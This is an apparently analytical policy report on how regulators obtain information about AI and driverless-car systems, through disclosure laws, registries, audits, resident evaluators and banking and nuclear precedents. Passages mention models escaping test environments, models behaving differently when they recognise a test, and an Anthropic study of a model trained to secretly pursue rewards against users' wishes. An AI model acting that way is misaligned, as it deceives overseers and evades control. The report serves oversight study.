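The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened its algorithm registry in March 2022. It began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news and products that people see. A company whose service could influence public opinion must file within ten working days of launching it, giving the type of algorithm, its purpose and a self-assessment of its security. In 2023 the government extended this duty to generative AI services for the public, which may also need a security assessment.

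China's regulator gets some design information without having to ask, including information about the data behind the algorithm. The public sees a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. Much of the effort, however, goes into controlling content. Developers of generative services have to check samples of their training data for forbidden material and test whether the model refuses certain questions. A regulator worried about agents that break out of test environments would have to ask for quite different facts.

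| Information | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE | China's registry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | In the file, on request; in outline at release for systemic-risk models | Not required | Type of algorithm and how it works in outline |
| Parameter count | In the file | Not required | Not listed in the regulation |
| Training method | In the file; in outline at release for systemic-risk models | Not required | Some information in the filing |
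| Training data | In the file, plus a public summary | Not required, but California's AB 2013 requires a public summary | Some information in the filing |
| Training compute | In the file | No figure required, though compute decides which developers the laws cover | Not listed in the regulation |
| Energy | In the file | Not required | Not listed in the regulation |
| Safety tests | Results to the AI Office for systemic-risk models | Public summary at release | Security self-assessment |
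| Incidents | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Outside the registry |
| Internal use | A general safety framework | Confidential summaries every quarter | Not covered |

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model. In California and New York, the public transparency report is due when the developer makes the model available to somebody else, and in the EU, the Model Report is due when the model goes on the market. By then, the developer's own staff may have used the model for months, often with fewer restrictions than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request in-house, and that they may let a model read private code or start training runs.

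Some AI laws are circular, and in-house models make the problem worse. A regulator can't demand the facts that would show the law applies until it has shown that it does. A federal bill from 2025 had this flaw. It would have let officials request code, data and model weights but gave them no way to find out whom to ask.

Suppose a large trading firm trains a very powerful model to help its analysts and never sells access to it, so no customer complains about it and no researcher tests it. California has no register of frontier developers, so its officials would have no particular reason to write to the firm. In New York, the firm would have to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating the model in the state, and renew the statement every two years.

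Registration puts the burden on developers, who know the facts. It also gives officials a list of companies to question and makes failing to register a breach. But outsiders can't distinguish a firm that illegally fails to register from one that doesn't need to. The register also identifies developers without showing which models they have or how capable those models are.

That is the larger gap, because any official could already name most of the leading developers. Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do that, they will never have to file the reports tied to release for those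 models. A developer would then have to tell outsiders less about a model it held back as dangerous than about a safer one it sold.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York would partly fill this gap. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The state receives a summary of this assessment, without the test data, and cannot independently check it. The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a system that a company assesses in January and then changes a little every day in February, through further training and new connections to other software. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to report.

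EU officials may learn even less about a model that its developer uses only internally. They can see the developer's general safety framework and hear about serious incidents, but the detailed Model Report is due only for models on the market. However, the Act covers putting an AI system into service for a company's "own use", and treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. The paper therefore concludes that EU law probably reaches most internal use, but nobody has tested this.

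The summer's incidents may test the Act, which exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

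On the paper's reading, a model could be exempt while engineers only test it and lose the exemption the next day, when they start using it for ordinary work. Officials would need to know exactly what staff were doing with the model, so they have to ask before they can be sure the law applies. The Commission can at least write to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both sell other models in the EU, but it would have a weaker basis for writing to the trading firm.

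### How much developers publish

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers disclose publicly. The researchers give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and compute used to build the company's main model, the model itself, and what happens after release.

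In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Big developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one.

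The average fell partly because the 2025 edition of the index used new indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The scores also date from before the EU could enforce its rules. Even so, IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list, though few choose to.

A company's score doesn't show whether what it published is true, or whether it has told a regulator more in private. A developer can also give different governments different amounts of information. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that the AI Act will influence other countries less than the EU's privacy law did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere with full documentation for Europe and very little elsewhere. An official in Brazil or Kenya might then know no more about a model's architecture than any reader of the developer's website, even though the AI Office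 had the full documentation.

### When disclosure misses its purpose

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three mistaken assumptions behind laws that require developers to describe their training data. One is that the required information will serve the law's purpose. Often it does not, a problem they call the specification gap.

An author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her novel. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include copyrighted work. Most developers train on a large part of the internet, so the answer will nearly always be yes, which doesn't tell her whether her book was included. To find out, she would need to search the training data, and Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires developers to allow this. Similarly, the 20-word answer about architecture fills in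 the field but would rarely help anyone decide whether a model is safe.

Lawmakers may also assume that companies will comply and tell the truth. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through California's unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that honestly lists its sources may give evidence to copyright owners who could sue it for far more, so a vague answer can be cheaper, a problem Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap.

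Checking the answers from outside is difficult even for experts. An inspector could prompt the model to recite the author's novel, but a model can memorise a text and still not reproduce it when asked. Research has also found that models can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by joining fragments learned elsewhere. The test could therefore miss a novel that is in the training data or wrongly suggest that it is there, so an inspector who wants to be sure needs the data.

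The third assumption is that accurate information will change what companies do. Shen and colleagues call the shortfall, when it doesn't, the impact gap. For example, after US law made sesame a declared allergen on food labels, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies ran less risk by over-reporting it than by leaving it out. People with the allergy then had more foods to avoid. Developers could similarly list thousands of data sources in no useful order, or write only "publicly available online content". Customers who object to how a model was trained may have no alternative if every good model was trained in much the same way.

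This last problem matters less for a regulator, which can order a company to change its product instead of having to find another one. A regulator with powers like those in Article 91 can also replace a badly chosen question with a better one, but it still has to find out whether the answer is true.

### Whether an agency can check the answers

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) argues that requiring disclosure is more difficult than it looks. An agency has to know what to ask for, which is hard if it doesn't know what companies are building. It then needs auditors or whistleblowers to catch false statements and omissions.

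The US government struggled to describe even its own use of AI. A 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI, but at most half of the agencies known to be using it did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. The agencies disagreed about definitions and lacked people who could apply them. A company that would prefer not to answer could make the same excuses, and it has a stronger reason to do so because, unlike the agencies, it has trade secrets to protect from competitors.

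AI developers often compare their disclosures to nutrition labels, which are not always accurate. Food regulators have far more scientists than any AI regulator, but they too have struggled to check companies' labels. Shen and colleagues report that when US officials tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two main food agencies nevertheless gave up random checks.

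Guha and colleagues also doubt that design details are the most useful thing to disclose. Researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how a model's architecture or training data shape its behaviour. In 2022 Meta trained a language model called Galactica on carefully selected scientific papers, and it still produced false science, much as models trained on the unfiltered web do. Someone who knew only about the training data would probably have expected it to be more accurate. Guha and colleagues think a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems would find error rates more helpful than a description of the network.

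They are right about the hospital, but an investigator can't tell from error rates alone whether a company has fixed the cause of a failure. An official also can't verify test results or architecture from a company's report alone, though a false claim about performance is more likely to be discovered once many people use the product.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups raised the same concern about the AI Act, pointing out that its most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a model directly when documents aren't enough. Most governments have no similar power. Schwab and colleagues found that, of twenty jurisdictions without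 a leading developer of their own, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

### The case for requiring disclosure anyway

Guha and colleagues give several arguments for disclosure. An agency that does not yet understand a technology can order companies to report whatever is relevant, then use the replies to decide what to ask next. Lawmakers who disagree about whether a technology is too dangerous to allow may still agree that the public should know who is using it. Reports of harm also build up into evidence that nobody has at the start. NHTSA got its first systematic picture of automated driving crashes from such reports.

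A duty to report can also improve what a company knows about itself. After US hedge funds had to disclose more, they changed their internal governance, and their reports became more accurate. Annex XI may have a similar effect on AI developers, because it makes them record the reasons for their main design choices. These records would be useful even if no official read them for years, because the company would still have the explanations after its engineers left, and anyone investigating an accident could ask for documents written before it.

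A written statement also lets investigators hold a company to what it said. NHTSA could show that Cruise's crash report was false because Cruise had made its claims in writing and the video contradicted them. If a developer tells the AI Office that its test agents can't reach the internet and one of them then hacks another company, officials can investigate that specific claim. Without the earlier statement, the developer could say it had always known about the risk and accepted it.

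A few months before California's governor signed SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told him in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the industry was opaque about how it acquires data, what safety practices it follows, how it tests models before release and what effects they have afterwards. Under the motto "trust but verify", they wanted published information to come with protection for whistleblowers, legal safeguards for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm. SB 53 included whistleblower protection and incident reports but didn't give the state a way to verify what developers write.

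Disclosure has drawbacks besides the help it can give attackers and competitors. Guha and colleagues warn that requiring developers to explain how a model reaches its answers could push them towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate.

Evidence from finance suggests that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on who reads it. Guha and colleagues cite one study in which new accounting rules brought benefits mainly in places that also increased enforcement. In the hedge fund study, disclosure helped without extra enforcement, but the investors reading the reports were professionals with money at stake. The EU's AI Office has technical staff who could serve as expert readers. In California, the confidential summaries go to an emergency services agency, which would need to hire or borrow people who can judge whether a risk assessment is thorough or merely well written.

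## Can a regulator examine the system for itself?

An official who reads a company's risk assessment sees only what the company chose to write. A regulator can gather its own evidence by examining the system, but examinations vary greatly in depth, from riding in a robotaxi to running experiments on the network that drives it. A legal right of access is therefore worth little until someone specifies what the regulator can access.

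### Five levels of access

The easiest way for a regulator to examine a system is to use it as a customer would. This doesn't require the company's consent, and the company can't prepare if officials don't say who they are. One ride can prove that a self-driving car illegally passes stopped school buses, but proving that it doesn't is much harder. If a car gets through 300 roadworks without an error, the regulator can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 times. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 times would take about 300,000 faultless passes, all with the same software. When the car does fail, the regulator can't determine the cause from its behaviour alone.

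Testers learn more about what a model can do if the company switches off its safeguards. With them on, a chatbot that doesn't explain how to break into a computer network may be unable to, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. Even with the safeguards off, the result is a minimum, because better instructions or tools might have got more out of the model. Measuring how well the safeguards work takes a second test with them on.

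The same problem arises with a car that has a separate layer to check its plans. Suppose the main model proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the layer catches 99 of every 100 such paths. The car does something dangerous once every million miles. From outside, it looks the same as a car whose main model is a hundred times better and whose checking layer does nothing. The first car depends on the layer, so a regulator would want to know whether both parts could miss the same unusual hazard. To find out, it could ask the company to run the main model in simulation without the layer.

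Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results do not guarantee good behaviour in ordinary use.

Logs and design files can show which parts exist and what passed between them in a particular case. They are most useful together. If a design file describes a layer that verifies every path, an inspector can search the logs for unverified paths. But a log contains only what engineers decided to record, and a design file may describe what they meant to build rather than what they built. Neither can show why a trained network produced the numbers in the log.

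Engineers can explain why they chose a threshold, which design they abandoned, and which files are out of date. They can also tell an inspector where to look, which saves a lot of time when there are millions of lines of code. But each engineer usually knows one part well and may be honestly mistaken about the rest. If Barr was right about the Camry's memory, NASA's engineers relied on a mistaken answer from Toyota that they could have checked against the hardware.

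The deepest level is white-box access to the code and the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. An inspector can read ordinary code and find the rule that caused a failure, as the auditors of the DNA program FST did. Weights can't be read this way, because there may be billions of them and no single one encodes a rule such as "ignore hand-held signs". They are useful mainly for experiments. An inspector can alter the sign in a recording and see which internal signals change, or retrain a model slightly to find out whether it is suppressing a skill it has. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that people who can only send queries will miss flaws that these methods expose.

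For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to secretly do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, even where users wouldn't want it. They then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This suggests that a regulator should ask for the training data as well as the weights, because the data contained strong clues and the weights alone might not have been enough. However, four teams are a very small sample.

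Even full access leaves two practical problems. The first is confirming that the weights on the test computer are the ones in the product. A company can help by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters a single number. But the inspector still needs a way to check the fingerprint of the weights in the deployed product, whether it runs in a car or on the company's servers. The second problem is theft. A copy of a leading model's weights would be very valuable to a competitor or a hostile government, so a developer has good reason to insist that inspectors work on its own machines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected government tests to require "structured access", which lets testers work with a model without holding a copy, and perhaps access to the weights as well.

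### What a vehicle authority audits

Vehicle type approval is the most established way for someone outside the company to examine a driving system before sale. The approval authority may do the examination itself, but it often relies on a "technical service", a testing organisation that it has designated and the manufacturer usually chooses and pays.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020 for cars that drive themselves on motorways, divides the manufacturer's documents into two sets. The manufacturer hands over the first, a formal package that describes what the system does, its limits and its safety concept. The package must also outline the software's architecture and identify the design methods and tools. The second set contains confidential material and analysis data. The manufacturer keeps these files but must open them for inspection at the time of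 approval, for example in its engineering offices, and keep them available for ten years after production ends. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles divide the documents in a similar way.

This is a reasonable answer to the secrecy problem, since sensitive files never leave the building. It also avoids the drawback of the deletion rule in the EU's AI Act, because an investigator can go back to the files years later. But the authority may have no copy of the material that would best explain the design, so a new official may not learn much from its records. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation accept each other's approvals, so an official in Spain may have to deal with a car whose confidential files only a German inspector has seen.

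Much of the audit concerns the safety case. In the roadworks example, the manufacturer might claim that the van is safe enough around construction workers. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the cameras detect hand-held signs at dusk, that the planner gives such a sign priority over a green light, and that the van slows down when its confidence is low. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as test results or an analysis of possible faults. The auditor checks whether the evidence supports the narrower claims and whether those claims together justify the main one. None of the claims in this example covers the remote adviser, so a good auditor would ask about that role.

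Safety cases suit AI because they don't presume a particular architecture. A company with a single end-to-end network can make one too, though it will have to rely more on tests of the whole system and less on analysis of the parts. Belfield notes that nuclear power plants have long needed safety cases, and suggests that AI developers could submit one before a large training run.

A safety case can also look thorough and be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers that had been present for decades. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe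 because it had flown for so long, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A robotaxi company with many millions of uneventful miles and its auditor could easily do the same.

In June 2026, countries approved a UN regulation on automated driving that extends this approach to driverless cars. The draft combined an audit of how the company manages safety, an assessment of its safety case, physical tests and reporting once the cars are on the road. A UN regulation normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the countries concerned, unless more than a fifth of them object. Authorities are therefore unlikely to approve any car under this one before early 2027, and it is too soon to know whether their audits will find much.

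The authority must also keep track of changes. A separate 2020 UN regulation on software updates requires manufacturers to identify the software relevant to an approval and record its versions. If an update affects the approved characteristics, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does, and Waymo's school bus fault is an example of how hard that judgement can be.

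### Testing general-purpose models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes further than vehicle approval in one respect, because it lets the Commission run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents are insufficient to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access through an API (the interface through which other programs send a model queries) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but this wording seems broad enough to cover them. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and a developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers.

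Before it demands access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This is sensible because testers who understand a system choose better tests. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to enforce these rules.

The British and American institutes have tested far more models, with the developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has no legal power to demand access, so what it learns about each system depends on what the developer agrees to provide.

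Such an agreement can include access that ordinary customers don't have. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testers ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as in public use. Because this kind of test measures what a model can do, testers don't need to know its architecture, and a government learns almost nothing about how the model works.

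Some developers have given testers more information. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that testers from the two institutes were more effective when it told them how its safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about. OpenAI reported the same month that American government testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Companies seldom publish accounts of tests that went badly for them, so these examples probably make the arrangement look better than it is, but they show that testers with inside knowledge can find faults the company missed.

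Access that depends on developers' consent is limited. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow". The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. The two institutes' work is an exception, but the claim describes most of the market. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If developers can choose their own auditors, the same objection will apply to those audits.

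Government testers can come under pressure too. The American testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although it is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Developers with friends in the White House might then expect a gentler test, while others might fear that their secrets would reach people outside the centre.

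### The Commission's demand for X's algorithm

Europe's experience with social media shows that legal access doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission inspect a very large online platform's premises, order access to its databases and algorithms, and require explanations of how they work. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X that covered, among other things, its recommender system, the software that decides which posts each user sees.

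On 17 January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over, within about a month, internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of 2025, which meant the company couldn't discard records of the old design before officials had looked at them. The Commission asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs as well, so that officials could study how posts spread and how X moderates them.

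In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision against the company. The decision concerned misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for outside researchers, all of which officials could largely establish from outside the company. It didn't cover the recommender. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to X's switch to a recommender based on xAI's model Grok, so a year after demanding documents, officials had to study a different system from the one they had asked about.

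X's history also shows that a regulator may need more than code to examine a system. In 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, it published much of its recommendation code but left out the training data and the model weights. Readers could see the general steps it used to select posts, but they couldn't run the system to find out whether it favoured a particular politician.

### What inspectors found in banks' models

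Banking offers much better evidence of what inspections can achieve, because supervisors there have examined banks' own models on a large scale and measured the effect.

A bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. Suppose it lends a company €100 million. If the risk weight is 50%, the loan counts as €50 million, and under a basic requirement of 8% the bank needs €4 million of capital for it. Large banks may calculate these weights with their own models if the supervisor approves. A model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so banks have a motive to underestimate risk.

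Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) and found that banks' models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

From 2016 to 2021 the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed such models across the euro area. It carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,800 findings. Inspectors could examine a bank's data, documentation and calculations and question the people who had built the model. The ECB also compared results across banks to treat similar shortcomings alike. If a model was too optimistic or the data were weak, the ECB could order the bank to fix the problem and to hold more capital in the meantime.

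The review raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic 8% requirement, that corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital. The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using internal models once they had corrected the faults.

These figures show that inspectors with deep access found many problems that the banks' own checks had not removed, and that the problems tended to favour the banks. The figures don't show that the corrected models were more accurate. Some of the increase came from supervisors adding a safety margin, and a supervisor that always demands more capital would also produce a large increase.

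There is a strong case for giving inspectors of AI systems a similar right to see data, files and calculations, because AI developers, like banks, have a motive to make their products look safe. But the ECB's job was easier in several ways. A typical credit model is small enough for an inspector to recalculate its results, and its predictions can be tested against whether borrowers repay. EU law also set out in detail how a bank should build such a model. AI inspectors have no comparable rulebook, and they can't check estimates of catastrophic risk against a large record of past catastrophes.

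Driverless cars are more like the banking case than chatbots are. A car predicts where pedestrians will go, and an inspector could test those predictions millions of times a day against what the pedestrians did. The ECB's review took about five years, which would be too slow for either cars or chatbots because developers would replace their models many times in that period. A regulator of AI would do better to inspect a few systems continuously than to plan one large review.

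### Evaluators inside the company

Three proposals before the US Congress would require outside examination of the most capable AI models, but they differ on who would do it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | What a developer must satisfy |
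| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The verification organisations resemble the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license and oversee them, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" working within AI companies. He and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act therefore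 disagree more about who should employ the examiners than about where they should work.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. This would close much of the gap in laws that require a full report only at release. It would also give officials a chance to hear information that never reaches a report. At Cruise, an official working in the company's office would probably have heard about the dragging before the company's paralegal did.

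*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes teams of federal examiners with full access to facilities and models. It cites as precedents the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in its contractors' factories. Oversight of nuclear plants and large banks has a mixed record.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and has typically kept at least two at each site. The plant's owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, a limit the commission sets so that they don't become too attached to it. An AI evaluator would need much the same rights, including a login they can use without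 a company employee present.

Inspectors can be on site and still not understand what they see, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the pressure. Inspectors had seen warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust, but hadn't recognised what they meant. The owner had also given the commission false information about the state of the lid. An evaluator at an AI company could just as easily see a strange result in a log and not recognise what it meant.

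Bank examiners made a comparable mistake at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank, whose London traders went on to lose about $6 billion. In January the traders' unit exceeded its risk limit, and the bank then switched to a new risk model that cut the reported risk by about half. Senate investigators found that the main supervisor had been notified of both events but hadn't followed up at the time, when somebody needed to ask why the new model showed so much less risk.

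Close supervision seems to help on average. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest American banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts, which get less of the supervisors' time. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and were no less profitable. This is evidence for more hours of skilled supervision, but supervisors need not be permanently based in the bank to provide them.

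Resident evaluators could also come to identify with the engineers around them. In one way the risk is greater than with a seconded expert, because resident evaluators see the same engineers every day and might hope to join them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk and let them compare designs, as the ECB did with banks' models. Developers would object that evaluators would take their secrets to other companies. The law could forbid evaluators to reveal those secrets, but they would still remember what they had learned.

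There are few enough leading developers to make the plan feasible. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal for compulsory government tests, counted roughly five and thought that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. But under that proposal the evaluators couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The tests would therefore have been effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to finish on time. Under the SAFE AI Act the commerce secretary could block a model, which gives a developer more reason to help the evaluators finish.

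The bill's timetable is its weakest point, as Hashim and colleagues argue. The secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the evaluators are among those measures, the government could stop a dangerous model during that time but would have no one inside the companies to identify it.

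## What goes wrong when rules rest on an outdated picture?

Lawmakers write rules with some picture of a technology in mind, and then the technology changes. An old rule can burden a new design because of a risk it doesn't have, for example by requiring a brake pedal in a car that nobody will drive. It can also miss a risk the design does have. A safety code for that car might cover its pedals and mirrors in detail but leave out how its software behaves at roadworks.

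Companies tend to complain that rules impose unnecessary burdens, while safety campaigners tend to complain that rules miss risks. Both can be right about the same rules, as they are about the American vehicle standards.

### Standards written for a human driver

NHTSA acknowledges that it has historically based the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards on the assumption that a human would drive. In 2019 it asked the public what to do about cars without manual controls. Its *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) sorts most of the obstacles in the agency's crash avoidance standards into three groups.

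Some standards require a control, such as Standard 135, on brakes, which requires a foot control and is the rule at issue in the Cybercab inquiry. Others only use a control in the test. Standard 126 covers electronic stability control, which helps stop a car from skidding. NHTSA tests it with a machine that attaches to the steering wheel and turns it in a precise pattern. If the car has no steering wheel, NHTSA can't run the test and the manufacturer can't know how the agency would check its work, even if the car resists skids well. The remaining obstacles are words such as "driver", which the regulations define as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control.

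Before deciding whether to drop the requirement for a foot brake, NHTSA tried to work out its purpose. It found that a pedal lets drivers brake while keeping full control of the steering, that all drivers know where to find it, and that without power brakes a leg can press harder than an arm. None of these reasons applies when software does the driving. Two law firms point out that a pedal could even be dangerous in a driverless car, because a passenger might press it and interfere with the driving system (Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*).

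An official who removes an old requirement can also be working from an incomplete picture. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said it was "pretty common sense" that a car no human will operate doesn't need mirrors, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But in 2019 NHTSA had noticed that people in a parked car also use the outside mirrors to check whether it is safe to get out. A robotaxi passenger needs to check too, to avoid opening the door into a cyclist's path. The car's sensors could do this better, by warning the passenger or holding the door shut, but only if somebody remembers that people used the mirrors for it.

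### Ten years to propose removing a pedal

Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car without a steering wheel or pedals. In February 2016 the agency replied that it could treat the driving system as the "driver" for some standards, but would have to start a formal rulemaking to consider changing the brake rule. It proposed the change in June 2026.

In between, NHTSA commissioned two rounds of research and asked for public comment in 2018 and 2019. In 2022 it finished updating 13 crash-protection standards, according to Sidley Austin. The last volume of the research came out in December 2025 and covered 23 standards, including those on brakes and stability control.

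One reason this took so long is that removing the word "pedal" doesn't tell a tester how to make the car brake. In 2019 NHTSA listed six options:

- let the car drive normally and measure what it does;
- have the car run a pre-programmed test manoeuvre;
- connect an external controller so that a tester can steer and brake;
- simulate the test;
- rely on the company's technical documents;
- test a similar vehicle that does have human controls.

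Most of these methods would make NHTSA more dependent on the manufacturer. If a car has a steering wheel, the agency can buy one and test it with its own machine. A pre-programmed manoeuvre would probably require it to use the company's software to test the company's car. That software could behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's did when it detected emissions tests and lowered its diesels' emissions only while they ran. Testing a similar vehicle avoids this problem, but someone then has to show that the two vehicles are similar enough.

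Under the June 2026 proposal, only vehicles with manual driving controls would need a brake pedal. A driverless vehicle would need an on-board system to command the brakes, so a company couldn't rely solely on braking signals from outside the car. Crowell & Moring explain that the stopping distance limits stay the same, but NHTSA would measure a driverless car's stopping distance from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command to brake, rather than from the moment someone applies force to a pedal. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20% slope for five minutes, facing uphill or downhill.

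NHTSA's old braking rule combined a performance requirement (stop within this distance) with a design requirement (use a foot pedal). The performance requirement is still useful three decades after it was written, which is good evidence for writing rules about results where possible. But to apply it to driverless cars, officials still needed to know one fact about the design, which was where the braking command begins.

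NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days at a law firm's request. By the end of July it had proposed changes to five standards, on brakes, gear displays, defrosting, wipers and tyre labels. The tyre label proposal covers where to put the label on a car that has no driver's side. Standard 126, NHTSA's 2019 example of an impossible test, was not among the five.

### What the delay cost

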